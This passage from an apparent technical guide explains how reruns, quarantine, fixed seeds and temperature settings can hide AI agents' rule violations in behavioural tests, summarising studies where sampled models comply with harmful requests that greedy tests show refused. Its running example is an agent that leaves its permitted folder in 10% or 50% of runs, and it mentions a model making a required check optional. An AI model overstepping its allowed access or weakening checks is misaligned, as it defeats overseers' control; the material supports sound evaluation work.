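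At a pass rate of 50%, the test is green on the first attempt half the time and after one or two failures another 37.5% of the time. So in 43% of these green results, the agent left its folder in at least one logged run.

Reruns also make it harder to find the change that caused the problem. Once the pass rate has fallen to 50%, each tested change has a one-in-eight chance of a red result, so the first red result comes, on average, on the eighth change. By then the team has probably merged the responsible change and several others, so the engineer whose change fails the test probably didn't cause the problem.

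The root of the trouble is that the folder test reverses Facebook's assumption. A broken calculator can't pass, so one pass settles the matter. An agent with a violation rate of 50% passes easily, while one verified violation proves that it can break the rule. For a rule that the agent must never break, a failure is conclusive and a pass is the hint to run the test again. If the tester reran passes instead of failures, with up to three runs and any violation giving a red result, the folder agent would get a red result 27% of the time, and the 50% agent 87.5% of the time. (Accepting any pass is reasonable when one success is enough, and the metric pass@k measures exactly that.)

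### Counting every run

Instead of rerunning failures, the team can choose the number of runs in advance, complete them all regardless of early results, and count every result. With 20 runs of each version, the agent would average 2 violations if its pass rate is 90% and 10 if it is 50%.

If the team treats six or more violations in 20 runs as a red result, the 90% agent will get one 1.1% of the time and the 50% agent 97.9% of the time. With three attempts and any pass accepted, the figures were 0.1% and 12.5%. The 20-run rule raises slightly more false alarms but detects almost every drop of this size. Because it takes a 10% violation rate as its starting point, it detects only a drop from that level of performance.

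Twenty runs per change are expensive compared with rerun on failure, which averages 1.11 runs for the 90% agent and 1.75 for the 50% agent. Kim and colleagues suggest handling rare failures in tiers, with a few runs for each change, more every night, and the most before a release or for tests with a history of flakiness. A team could do the same with the folder test, and a nightly batch of 20 runs would narrow the search for a harmful change to one day's changes.

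A team that already reruns failures can recover much of the information by recording every attempt and dividing total passes by total attempts across many changes. The folder agent averages 0.999 passes in 1.11 attempts per change, which gives the correct pass rate of 0.9.

Counting only final results gives the wrong answer, 99.9%. Averaging the pass rates of individual changes also gives a wrong answer, 94.8%, because a change that needed three attempts gets the same weight as one that needed a single attempt. Reruns don't distort the estimate as long as nobody discards the failures.

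### Quarantining a model test

Quarantine removes tests whose results vary, and the results of a model test vary most when its pass rate is near the middle. In ten runs, the chance of seeing at least one pass and at least one failure is

1 − p^10 − q^10.

This is 10% for an agent with a violation rate of 1%, 65% for the folder agent and 99.8% for an agent that breaks the rule half the time.

A test case in which the agent breaks the rule every time gives consistent results, so it stays in the suite and rightly blocks the release. But a model that usually follows its rules will have few such cases. Most of its violations will come from borderline cases, where it follows the rule only some of the time, and quarantine removes those cases. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, found a matching pattern in four small models, whose decisions varied more on the harmful requests they complied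 with more often.

Suppose a suite has 100 test cases, and the agent breaks the rule in 0.1% of runs in 80 of them, in 10% of runs in 15, and in half of runs in the remaining 5. Running each case once will produce about 4.1 violations on average. If the team quarantines the 20 cases with mixed results, the average falls to 0.08. The reported violation rate drops from about 4% to 0.1%, although the agent has not changed.

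Facebook's system would have a similar effect. The folder agent has no broken state in which it always fails, so the model would estimate b near zero and f near 10%. That value of f would be an accurate estimate of the violation rate, but the system would label it test flakiness. If the rate then rose to 50%, the system would send a ticket to the test's owner. If the results kept varying, it would stop running the test on proposed changes, and the developers would lose the test that showed the agent had become worse.

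The ticket also goes to the wrong person, because the owner of the folder test can't make the agent behave better. They can make the results more consistent by weakening the rule, for instance by letting the agent read files anywhere and forbidding only changes. This would repeat the mistake in the Uber example, where the language model made the required call optional.

A milder form of quarantine suits model tests better. A commenter on Micco's post described a team that stops unreliable tests from blocking merges but keeps them in a separate suite, which it tries to run hundreds of times for each build. The folder test could go in such a suite. A single run fails on about one change in ten whether or not the change did any harm, so it is reasonable not to let one run block a merge. But the violation rate from the repeated runs must still be able to stop a release, because otherwise nobody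 has to act on it.

### Failures caused by the environment

Both routines are easier to defend when something outside the product causes the failures. Ge and Zhang examined 15 flaky builds with network problems, and a rerun solved the problem in all 15. Facebook found that with some end-to-end testing frameworks, even the simplest test fails up to 10% of the time. A perfect product tested this way could have the same one-in-ten failure record as the folder agent, and rerunning its failures would discard only noise.

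Quarantine is also appropriate for a model test that is itself broken. If the setup program sometimes fails to create the settings file, the team can quarantine the folder test until somebody fixes it, as long as everyone knows that the rule is untested in the meantime.

Developers of agent benchmarks have written rules for such cases. In *SWE-Residual* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, testers restart a run from a fresh copy of its initial state if a network, model-service or container failure interrupts it (a container is an isolated environment in which a program runs). If only the final check breaks down, they repeat it on the saved result where possible. An agent that uses up its budget without solving the task fails. In *BrainBench* (2026), which tests models on recordings of brain activity, testers also replace runs interrupted by infrastructure problems, but keep failures caused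 by the model's planning, code or use of tools.

The distinction is harder to apply when the agent can damage its own environment. *InfraBench* (2026) tests agents that manage servers and networks, and retries a run only if it failed before the agent could start work. Once the agent can start, every attempt gets a score, so an agent "cannot earn a retry by breaking its own environment". If the damage prevents the final check from running, the attempt scores zero.

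These rules are based on the cause of the interruption, and they suit benchmarks of skill, where an interrupted run usually hasn't succeeded at anything yet. But an interrupted run of the folder test may already contain a violation, because the agent could leave its folder before the container crashes. The tester therefore has to search the log before restarting. The tester should report any violation found there, but leave all interrupted runs out of the violation rate, including the clean ones.

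Excluding a few runs changes the pass rate only slightly. In *TerminalWorld* (2026), a benchmark of command-line tasks, errors in the testing software affected between 2.5% and 5.5% of runs, depending on the model. The paper gives the pass rate both with and without these runs. If an agent passes 60 of 100 runs and 5 of the other 40 had such errors, its pass rate is 60% with those 5 runs included and 63% without them.

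*Benchmarks as Software* (2026), a paper on the agent benchmark Terminal-Bench, leaves roughly 27% of runs out of its failure analysis because of infrastructure errors. It keeps runs that reach the time limit and grades whatever the agent had done by then. 11.8% of these timed-out runs pass.

If the folder test lost as many runs, 730 of 1,000 would remain, and 73 violations among them would give a rate of 10%. But if nobody could check the other 270, the rate across all 1,000 runs could be anywhere from 7.3%, if none of them had a violation, to 34.3%, if all did. A tester who blames the environment for some failures should say how many runs they left out and why, and give the violation rate with and without those runs.

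## Fixed seeds and temperature zero

Reruns and quarantine deal with a result that already varies. Engineers can also try to stop the variation by fixing the random seed in ordinary software or setting a language model's temperature to zero. Either step can make a flaky test give the same result every day. For the folder test, that result would still give no more information about the agent's violation rate than a single run.

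### What a seed does in a software test

Programs usually get their random numbers from a pseudo-random generator, an algorithm that calculates each number from an internal state and then updates the state. The seed sets the starting state. The numbers look random, but the same seed gives the same sequence. Hydari and Iqbal add that the program must use the numbers in the same order.

With a fixed seed, the test for the function that crashes when a random byte is 0 draws the same byte every time. About one seed in 256 produces a 0, and an engineer who happened to choose one would find the bug at once and could reproduce it at will. With any other seed, the test always passes and the bug stays in the code.

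A failure after a pass now means that something has changed, but the test checks one input instead of 256.

A fixed seed is also likely to be one that passes, because developers often fix the seed to get rid of a failure. Dutta, Arunachalam and Misailovic (2022), in *To Seed or Not to Seed?*, examined 114 machine-learning projects and found 461 tests that fail without their seeds. They call the fixed seed a "workaround" that can hide bugs triggered only by a different sequence of computations.

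The researchers also found that fixing the seed makes tests more brittle. If a developer adds one harmless random draw early in a program, every later draw gives a different number, and a test that has passed for years may fail. For 42 of the tests, they tried other remedies, such as changing the algorithm's settings or the limits in the assertion. Developers had accepted 19 of these repairs when the paper appeared.

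### Why a hosted model varies at temperature zero

At temperature zero, the software running a model uses greedy decoding, always taking the most probable next token. In the customer-support example, the model would look up the order every time, because the token for that action has the highest probability, 0.637. There is no random draw, so a seed has no effect, and the same request should always produce the same text.

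In practice it often doesn't, partly because of rounding. A computer stores most numbers to a limited count of significant digits, so the order in which it adds them can change the sum. Suppose it kept three digits. Adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which rounds to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,230 + 8 = 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

A language model calculates its token scores from an enormous number of such sums, on graphics processors (GPUs) with many cores working in parallel. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 blog post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, shows that the unpredictable order in which cores finish does not fully explain the variation, although it is a common explanation. When the company's researchers repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, they got exactly the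 same result each time. The calculation that produces a model's scores normally avoids operations whose result depends on which core finishes first.

The order of the additions does depend on the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. With many requests, the software can give each core a whole sum. With few, this would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each sum among several cores and add up the partial results. The batch size depends on how many other customers are using the service. The server would give identical answers for an identical batch, but a customer can't see or choose the batch. Hydari and Iqbal note that many servers also regroup requests while generating text, so the batch can change in the middle of an answer.

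The resulting differences are usually tiny, and most have no effect on greedy decoding. They matter when two tokens are almost equally probable. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal et al., 2026) gives the example of a recipe that calls for sugar, flour and either eggs (probability 0.500) or butter (0.499). A rounding difference can make the model choose butter instead of eggs, and everything it writes afterwards depends on that choice.

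Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, at temperature zero, to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, an open-weight model. The 1,000 answers, each 1,000 tokens long, included 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". A judge that required the word "Queens" in that sentence would have failed 8 of the 1,000 runs, even though no tokens were sampled at random.

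The researchers then replaced the routines that do the additions with versions that always add in the same order, whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were now identical.

The fix slows the model down. One GPU running a smaller model, Qwen-3-8B, produced 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens in 26 seconds with the standard software. The first version of the fix took 55 seconds, and an improved version took 42 seconds, 62% longer than the standard software.

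The developers of SGLang, an open-source program for running models, later built on this work. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports that their deterministic mode takes 34.35% longer on average. This average covers two of the three versions of one central routine that they tested, and adding the third raises it to about 39%. The figures are only loosely comparable with those of Thinking Machines Lab because the workloads differed. LMSYS recommends the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

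SGLang's deterministic mode also works above temperature zero. It adds a random-looking number, calculated from a seed, to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. These numbers follow a distribution that keeps each token's usual probability of being picked. The same request with the same seed therefore produces the same text, and a different seed produces a new sample.

### How large the numerical differences are

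In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how much rounding affects benchmark scores. They ran four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on five sets of mathematics and programming problems. They mainly used greedy decoding, but also tested ordinary sampling on two of the mathematics sets. Two of the models were reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. With greedy decoding, they ran each model in 12 configurations, combining two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes.

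They repeated this in three number formats. BF16, a common choice for running models, uses 16 bits and keeps two to three significant decimal digits. FP16 also uses 16 bits but is slightly more precise. FP32 uses 32 bits and keeps about seven digits. The table gives the standard deviation of each model's accuracy across the 12 configurations, in percentage points, on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems.

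| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

With only 30 problems, one answer is worth 3.3 points, so the largest figure corresponds to nearly three problems. The reasoning models varied more. Their answers are much longer, so an early difference has more text in which to grow, and the two most likely tokens are often almost equally probable.

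Answers with different text can still get the same verdict. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems, more than 90% of the first model's answers diverged between configurations in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. Yet the standard deviation of its accuracy in BF16 was only 1.04 points. So either most of the diverging answers got the same verdict, or the gains and losses largely canceled out.

Running a model in FP32 (32-bit floating point) roughly doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues therefore propose storing the model in 16 bits and converting each part to 32 bits just before calculating with it. This kept the share of diverging answers below 3.4% and used 34% less memory than running the whole model in FP32. They also criticize the common practice of reporting a benchmark score from a single run with a fixed seed, and recommend either several sampled runs with error bars or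 greedy decoding in FP32.

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) examined token probabilities instead of the finished text. They ran four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters on four kinds of processor. They grouped each test question with others in batches of 2, 4, 8 or 16, repeated every setting 50 times, and recorded the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at each step. About 90% of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01 percentage points across the 50 runs, and about 1% varied by as much as 5 points.

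The 90% figure is partly a result of looking at ten tokens, most of which have almost no chance of selection. Nearly all the movement occurred among probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9, which the softmax function explains. If a token has one rival and a rounding difference raises its score by 0.1, a probability of 50% rises to 52.5%, but a probability of 99% rises only to 99.1%.

Fu and colleagues found that the probabilities varied more in larger batches, whereas Yuan and colleagues found more variation in smaller ones. This may be because Fu and colleagues used one GPU at a time and Yuan and colleagues used two or four. Neither study covers the largest commercial models.

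Shifting probabilities also mean that a fixed seed doesn't guarantee the same output at ordinary temperatures. In the customer-support example, the system looks up the order if the random number is below 0.637, so a seed that produces 0.635 leads to a look-up. If rounding lowers the look-up's probability to 0.630, the same seed leads the system to escalate the case. If each token had a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing this way, a 1,000-token answer would differ from its earlier version about 63% of the time.

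### Controls in current commercial interfaces

OpenAI introduced a seed setting in November 2023 and promised developers "(mostly) consistent outputs" in its guide *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023), which it has since archived. It also began returning a code called the system fingerprint, so that developers could notice changes to its systems that might alter the output. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud service, warns in its documentation that "determinism isn't guaranteed", even if both the seed and the fingerprint stay the same.

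OpenAI appears to be dropping the seed parameter. According to a developer's post on its forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, the Chat Completions interface still accepts a seed but marks it as deprecated, and the Responses interface has no seed parameter. OpenAI recommends Responses for new projects.

Temperature is disappearing from some models too. LiteLLM, which makes software for sending requests to different companies' models, tells users to leave the temperature unset for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra because OpenAI rejects requests that include it. A table in the forum thread *Request for Compatibility Matrix* lists the earlier GPT-5.2 as accepting a temperature if the user sets its reasoning effort, which controls how much it reasons before answering, to "none". OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* lists "low" as that model's lowest effort, and OpenAI doesn't offer "none"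 for the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol either.

As of its *Changelog* entry of 24 November 2026, OpenAI recommended its newer GPT-6.2 models for production use. Its interface reference warns that the available settings differ between models, particularly newer reasoning models, so testers have to check them again after every upgrade. If the folder agent runs on a model without a seed or temperature setting, its testers can't make it repeat the same behavior and have to measure how often it breaks the rule. A team that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can still use deterministic software, though it runs slower.

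### A reproducible run and a representative sample

Suppose the team has full control, runs the folder agent on deterministic software, sets the seed to 42 and adds the test to its continuous integration. Since the agent stays inside its folder in 90% of runs, the first run has a 90% chance of passing. Every later run of the same agent will repeat the first one, token for token.

With a fixed seed, if the first run passes, a thousand reruns will also pass, even though the agent still goes outside its folder in one of every ten runs for its users. If the team had chosen one of the 10% of seeds that lead to a violation, the same agent would fail every rerun. An agent with a 50% violation rate would also pass all thousand reruns for half of all seeds.

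The formula (1 − q)^n doesn't apply to runs that share a seed, because they are not independent. The chance that thirty independent runs of the folder agent all pass is 4%. If the runs share a seed, the chance is 90%, the same as for a single run.

A run is reproducible if the tester can repeat it exactly. A sample of runs is representative if violations occur in it as often as they do for users, apart from chance variation. Joshi and colleagues make a similar distinction between bitwise determinism, where the output is identical every time, and distributional reproducibility, where outputs may differ but each possible outcome keeps the same frequency. The folder test measures how often violations occur, so it needs distributional reproducibility, but a fixed seed provides only bitwise determinism.

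Joshi and colleagues also argue that deterministic runs systematically underestimate rare dangerous behavior, but this isn't quite right for a seed chosen at random. One seed in ten makes the folder agent appear to fail every time, so the error can go either way and averages out over many seeds. Deterministic runs do underestimate the behavior if the team looks for a seed that passes, as developers often do with flaky tests.

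Greedy decoding can make a test miss failures because it always picks the most likely token. Suppose an agent must stay in its folder, and its only violations come from a 1% chance of leaving at each of many steps. It might leave often in sampled runs, but it would never leave under greedy decoding.

A seeded test can also miss a change in the agent. In the customer-support example, the system denies a request only if the random number falls at the very top of the range. If an update raised the chance of a denial from 1.9% to 49%, a seed that produced 0.50 would still not lead to a denial, so the test would keep passing.

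In a long agent run, an update will probably change some token, and the rest of the run will then be different. The seeded test therefore in effect makes one new draw for each version of the agent. It has about a 10% chance of failing if the violation rate is still 10%, and about a 50% chance if the rate has risen to 50%. This is no better than a single unseeded run, but it looks more reliable because the result stays constant between updates.

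### What fixed seeds are good for

A seed is useful for replaying a failure. If the tester uses a new seed for every run and logs it, twenty runs give twenty different draws, and the tester can repeat any of them. Logging a new seed for each run would also help with the function that crashes on zero. Its test would eventually draw a zero byte, and the engineer could then use the logged seed to reproduce the crash every time.

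Replaying an agent's run requires more than reusing the seed. Hydari and Iqbal note that a seed can't keep a web page or database unchanged, or prevent a server from timing out. They recommend recording the full text the model received and the result of every tool call, then reusing those results during the replay. With a hosted model, even this may produce a different run, so the original log remains the evidence of what the agent did.

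Fixed seeds also help with debugging because they let an engineer change one part of the system at a time. Hydari and Iqbal suggest using seeded runs before a release to find out whether a change in behavior comes from, for example, how the program assembles the instructions, the code that interprets the model's output, or a new model version. If a tester suspects that the folder agent searched the disk because of a server error, they can replay the run up to the error, substitute a normal response, and see what the agent does next.

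One replay can't show that a repair worked. Suppose seed 7 makes the agent leave its folder, and an engineer rewrites a sentence of the instructions in a way that doesn't change the violation rate. The new wording still shifts the probabilities slightly, so the agent will probably take a different path and has about a 90% chance of staying inside the folder, which would make the rewrite look like a success.

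Reusing seeds can also make comparisons between two versions more precise. Suppose the old version of the agent has a violation rate of 10% and the new one 20%, and the team runs each 100 times. With independent draws, the measured difference has a standard error (the typical error due to chance) of 5 percentage points. If the team uses the same 100 seeds for both versions, and every seed that makes the old version fail also makes the new one fail, the standard error falls to 3 points.

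Agents rarely get the full benefit of a shared seed. After the first token that differs, the same random numbers apply to different text, and the two runs may soon be no more alike than runs with unrelated seeds. Fixing the seed of the test's setup program is often more useful. If that program generates the script and the surrounding folders at random, the same seeds give both versions the same 100 scenarios, so neither version gets an easier set. The team should still let the model's own draws vary. To compare two judges, the team can have both label the same saved logs, which removes the agent's variation from the comparison.

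## How temperature changes the result of a behavioral test

Unlike the seed, which only determines which of a model's possible answers a tester draws, temperature changes how likely each answer is. Two teams can therefore run the same test case on the same model at different temperatures and get different violation rates, even if neither makes a mistake.

### The formula and a two-token example

In the customer-support example, each token's probability was proportional to e^z, where z is the token's score. When the user sets a temperature T, the software divides every score by T first, so the probability of token i becomes

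e^(z_i/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T),

where the sum runs over all tokens j. At T = 1 the division changes nothing. A lower temperature widens the gaps between the scores and favors the likeliest tokens, and a higher one narrows the gaps. The system in that example denies the customer's request 1.9% of the time at T = 1, 0.08% of the time at T = 0.5 and 7.9% of the time at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the highest-scoring token takes all the probability, which is why people call greedy decoding temperature zero.

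Suppose a user makes a harmful request and the model has only two possible next tokens, "refuse" and "comply". At temperature T, their probabilities depend only on the gap d between their scores, and the lower-scoring token has probability 1/(1 + e^(d/T)). The table gives the chance that the model complies in two cases.

| Temperature | "Refuse" leads by 3 points | "Comply" leads by 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|
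| Greedy decoding | 0% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 0.005% | 84% |
| 0.7 | 1.4% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 4.7% | 62% |
| 2.0 | 18% | 56% |

Greedy decoding turns the violation rate on each request into 0% or 100%. If a suite has 100 requests on which "refuse" leads "comply" by 3 logits, a greedy test finds no violations, although users at T = 1 would get about five. If "comply" leads by 0.5 on all 100, the greedy test finds 100 violations, while users at T = 1 would get about 62. So a greedy test can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. Raising the temperature moves both rates toward 50%, which increases violations in the first case and reduces them in the second.

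The same arithmetic applies to the folder agent if a single choice between two tokens decides whether it leaves. The odds that it stays are 9 to 1 at T = 1 and 9^(1/T) to 1 at other temperatures. Its violation rate is 25% at T = 2, 4.2% at T = 0.7 and 0.07% at T = 0.3. The chance that thirty runs all pass is 98% at T = 0.3 and 4% at T = 1. The agent meets a 95% pass-rate threshold at T = 0.7 but not at T = 1.

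### Why whole answers can behave differently

*Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) points out that a real answer has hundreds of tokens, and its probability is the product of all their probabilities. A model can also refuse in many different words. Suppose that at T = 1 it opens its answer with "Sure" 40% of the time and with one of three refusals 25%, 20% and 15% of the time. It refuses in 60% of answers, but greedy decoding picks "Sure" because no single refusal is as likely. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises compliance from 40% to 56%, so a model that usually refused now usually complies.

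The first few tokens of a response matter most. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su et al., 2026) found that 87 of Qwen2.5-7B's 91 refusals to one set of harmful requests under greedy decoding began with "I'm sorry, but I". At T = 2, 43% of sampled answers to such requests departed from the greedy opening within four tokens. About half of those still refused in other words, so a different token doesn't always mean a different decision.

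*Leak@k* (2025) tests models that developers have trained to forget sensitive information. Sometimes the sampler draws the first token of a forgotten fact. The model then assigns much higher probability to the tokens that complete the fact, so the rest of the answer tends to follow.

Most software also limits which tokens the sampler may draw. A common setting, top-p, keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Suppose p is 0.9, the software applies the temperature first, and "refuse" leads by 3 points. At T = 1, "refuse" has a probability of 95.3% and is the only token kept, so the model never complies. Above a temperature of about 1.37, "refuse" falls below 90% and "comply" is kept too, so the chance of complying jumps from zero to just over 10%. A test report that gives the temperature but not top-p is therefore incomplete.

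At high temperatures, a model's text may also stop making sense. Howard and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B with its standard top-p of 0.9, and their detector flagged 70.5% of its answers as incoherent or repetitive at T = 1.5 and 99.97% at T = 2. Nonsense doesn't help anyone with a harmful request, so a test that counts only compliance will pass it. The folder test would also pass an agent that wrote gibberish and never opened a file.

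### Flip rates in four open models

Larsen's study (current version October 2026) measures how much refusals vary with temperature and seed in four open-weight models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Larsen sent each model 876 harmful requests from two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, without the additions that attackers use to get around a model's training. Each model answered every request with five seeds at each of four temperatures, for a total of 70,080 answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

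A request "flips" at a given temperature if its five answers don't all receive the same label. The table gives the percentage of requests that flipped at each temperature.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 4.9 | 5.1 | 12.0 | 9.2 | 7.8 |
| 0.3 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 17.6 | 15.4 | 13.9 |
| 0.7 | 11.3 | 17.2 | 18.6 | 20.1 | 16.8 |
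| 1.0 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 18.4 | 22.8 | 19.4 |

The average flip rate more than doubles from greedy decoding to T = 1, although Qwen 3 8B's rate hardly changes above T = 0.3. Across all 20 answers, between 18% and 28% of requests flipped, depending on the model.

Those figures probably miss some of the variation. If a request gets a different label in one answer out of ten, five answers will all get the same label 59% of the time, and the request will then count as stable. But a flip needn't involve a harmful answer, because a change from refusal to partial compliance also counts. When Larsen repeated the analysis with only two labels, the overall flip rate fell from 24.9% to 17.8% if partial compliance counted as compliance, and to 11.4% if it counted as refusal.

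Larsen found that decisions varied more on requests the models complied with more often. This finding is based on a stability index, the share of a request's 20 answers that received the most common label. The index's rank correlation with the compliance rate was between −0.47 and −0.70 in the four models. Part of this correlation is built into the index, because when a model refuses a request most of the time, each compliant answer raises the compliance rate and lowers the index.

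Stability varied by topic. Of the 112 requests for copyrighted material, the topic with the highest compliance rate (45.9%), 89% were unstable, meaning that the most common label covered fewer than 16 of the 20 answers. None of the 15 requests about self-harm were unstable. Larsen suggests that the models had clear guidance on self-harm but not on copyright. The topic categories are rough because Larsen assigned them afterwards with a keyword search.

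### Why compliance can fall as temperature rises

Labels became less stable at higher temperatures, but the compliance rate did not rise steadily and was lowest at T = 1, at 3.0%. Larsen warns that the low rate may reflect incoherent answers rather than safer behavior. The models sampled without top-p or any similar limit, which makes incoherence more likely.

The two-token formula allows another explanation. Suppose "refuse" leads by 6 points on 95 requests and "comply" leads by 0.5 on the other 5. The model then complies with 5% of requests under greedy decoding and 3.3% at T = 1, because sampling turns some of the greedy violations into refusals and adds very few new violations. Larsen's data aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations without a check for incoherent text.

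Howard and colleagues found that refusals weaken as temperature rises. They ran seven open-weight models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, on 2,650 harmful and harmless requests. For each request that a model refused under greedy decoding, they drew ten answers at each of three temperatures. At T = 1, between 3% and 17% of these requests, depending on the model, got at least one coherent answer that wasn't a refusal. The range was 6% to 26% at T = 1.5 and 15% to 38% at T = 2, and the share rose with each step in temperature for every model.

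*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports a similar trend in two models that reason before answering. Even after additional safety training, the models gave more harmful answers as the temperature rose, with a sharp increase above 0.8 on one benchmark.

Howard and colleagues' result is compatible with Larsen's. Howard and colleagues selected requests that the model refused under greedy decoding, so sampling could only preserve or lose those refusals. Larsen counted all the requests, including those the models complied with under greedy decoding, where sampling could produce new refusals. Some of the refusals in Howard and colleagues' set were also unnecessary because the requests were harmless, so losing them does no harm.

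### Judge noise in identical answers

Some of the flips in Larsen's study came from the judge. With greedy decoding, Llama 3.1 8B gave byte-identical answers with all five seeds for 73.4% of requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so for 17.6%. Answers to the other requests differed because of rounding, as in other greedy runs. When all five answers were identical, any disagreement among their labels must come from the judge.

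When a model's answers to a request were identical, the judge still gave mixed labels on 1 of 643 requests for Llama and 9 of 154 for Qwen 2.5. At least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips under greedy decoding were therefore false. The true number may be much higher. If the judge were equally inconsistent on all 876 requests, about 51 would flip through judge noise alone, although requests with identical answers may not be typical of the rest. The table therefore does not show that Qwen 2.5 changes its decision on 9.2% of requests under greedy decoding.

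Larsen had left the judge at its default temperature of 1.0, which probably contributed to the noise. The judge's temperature can be set separately from that of the model being tested. Users never see the judge's outputs, so setting its temperature as low as the provider allows loses nothing and removes much of the inconsistency.

Larsen had a second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, label the answers of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The judges agreed on 89.1% of the labels. When Larsen counted only the answers they agreed on, the flip rate for these two models fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Larsen notes that the judges may disagree on the borderline answers a model gives when its decision varies, so the drop isn't a measure of judge noise.

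The study tested only four small models with direct requests, so its results may not hold for larger models or for disguised requests. No human checked the labels, and five seeds per temperature are too few to estimate the violation rate of a single request.

### One greedy answer against 10,000 sampled answers

Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, had already found that greedy tests falsely indicated success in safety training and in making models forget information. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (April 2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, compared greedy decoding with sampling on a much larger scale. They gave five models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without any added attack. Each model answered every request once with greedy decoding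 and 10,000 times at T = 1. A model trained for that benchmark judged the answers, and the table gives the share of requests with at least one answer judged harmful.

| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 answers at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The greedy test can't distinguish Llama 3.1 8B from Qwen 2.5 7B, but under repeated sampling, Llama gave harmful answers to about 32 more requests than Qwen did.

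The two columns differ in both temperature and number of answers, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of temperature. A single answer at T = 1 would also have missed most of these failures. In the right-hand column, a request that gets one harmful answer in 10,000 counts as much as one that gets a harmful answer every time, so the figures there aren't violation rates.

With so many answers, even a very accurate judge can produce many false failures. If it wrongly labeled one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful, a model that never gave a harmful answer would still appear to fail on 63% of the requests. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that the judge can be wrong. If its errors were spread evenly over Olmo 3 7B's answers, it wrongly labeled at most about one in 50,000 of them, because a higher rate would have pushed that model's result above 17.9%. The judge may make more mistakes on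 other models' answers, so some of the 74.0% for Llama 3.1 8B could be false.

Kapoor and colleagues estimate the probability of a harmful answer without drawing thousands of samples. They follow the most likely tokens at each step to build a tree of possible continuations, label the ends of the branches, and add up the probabilities of the harmful ones. None of their four models gave a harmful greedy answer to any of 100 requests, yet the estimated probability of a harmful continuation was 0.4% for two Qwen 2.5 models and 21% for Mistral 7B. If a model were choosing between just two tokens, a 21% chance of the harmful one would correspond to a logit lead of only 1.3 for "refuse". The tree leaves out unlikely tokens and stops at a fixed length, so it can miss harm that appears late in an answer or follows an improbable opening.

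In a second study from April 2026, *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, Luo and Gowda sampled one to five answers per request from four small models and counted a request as a failure if any answer was harmful. The failure rate rose with the number of answers, but most of the increase came by the third. They conclude that about three answers reveal most of the harmful behavior a tester can observe in practice.

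That conclusion holds only for common failures. A model that complies with a request half the time has an 87.5% chance of doing so at least once in three answers, and two more answers add only 9 points. If it complies 1% of the time, the chance is 3% with three answers and 5% with five, so such a request barely affects a curve that ends at five answers. Angell and colleagues kept finding new failures after thousands of answers. Luo and Gowda's evidence is also weaker because they labeled answers with simple rules, and one of their models, distilgpt2, is much less capable than current chat models. The Gemma model in their study produced only four harmful outputs with three answers per request.

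### The temperature a test should use

A test should use the temperature, top-p and similar limits that users will get. The folder agent's pass rate was 90% at one setting and may differ at others.

Many safety tests use temperature zero. *When Choices Become Risks* (2026), which tests whether models give harmful help when a request comes as a multiple-choice question, sets the temperature to zero "to reduce sampling variance" where it can and uses the default for models without a temperature setting. This makes comparisons between the models harder to interpret, since some answers are greedy and others may be sampled. But the default is probably what users of the models without the setting get.

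Speculative decoding speeds up a model by letting a smaller one propose tokens for it to check. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026) found that this had almost no effect on safety in 48,072 samples. The paper limits this result to greedy decoding and recommends testing again before anyone relies on it at higher temperatures.

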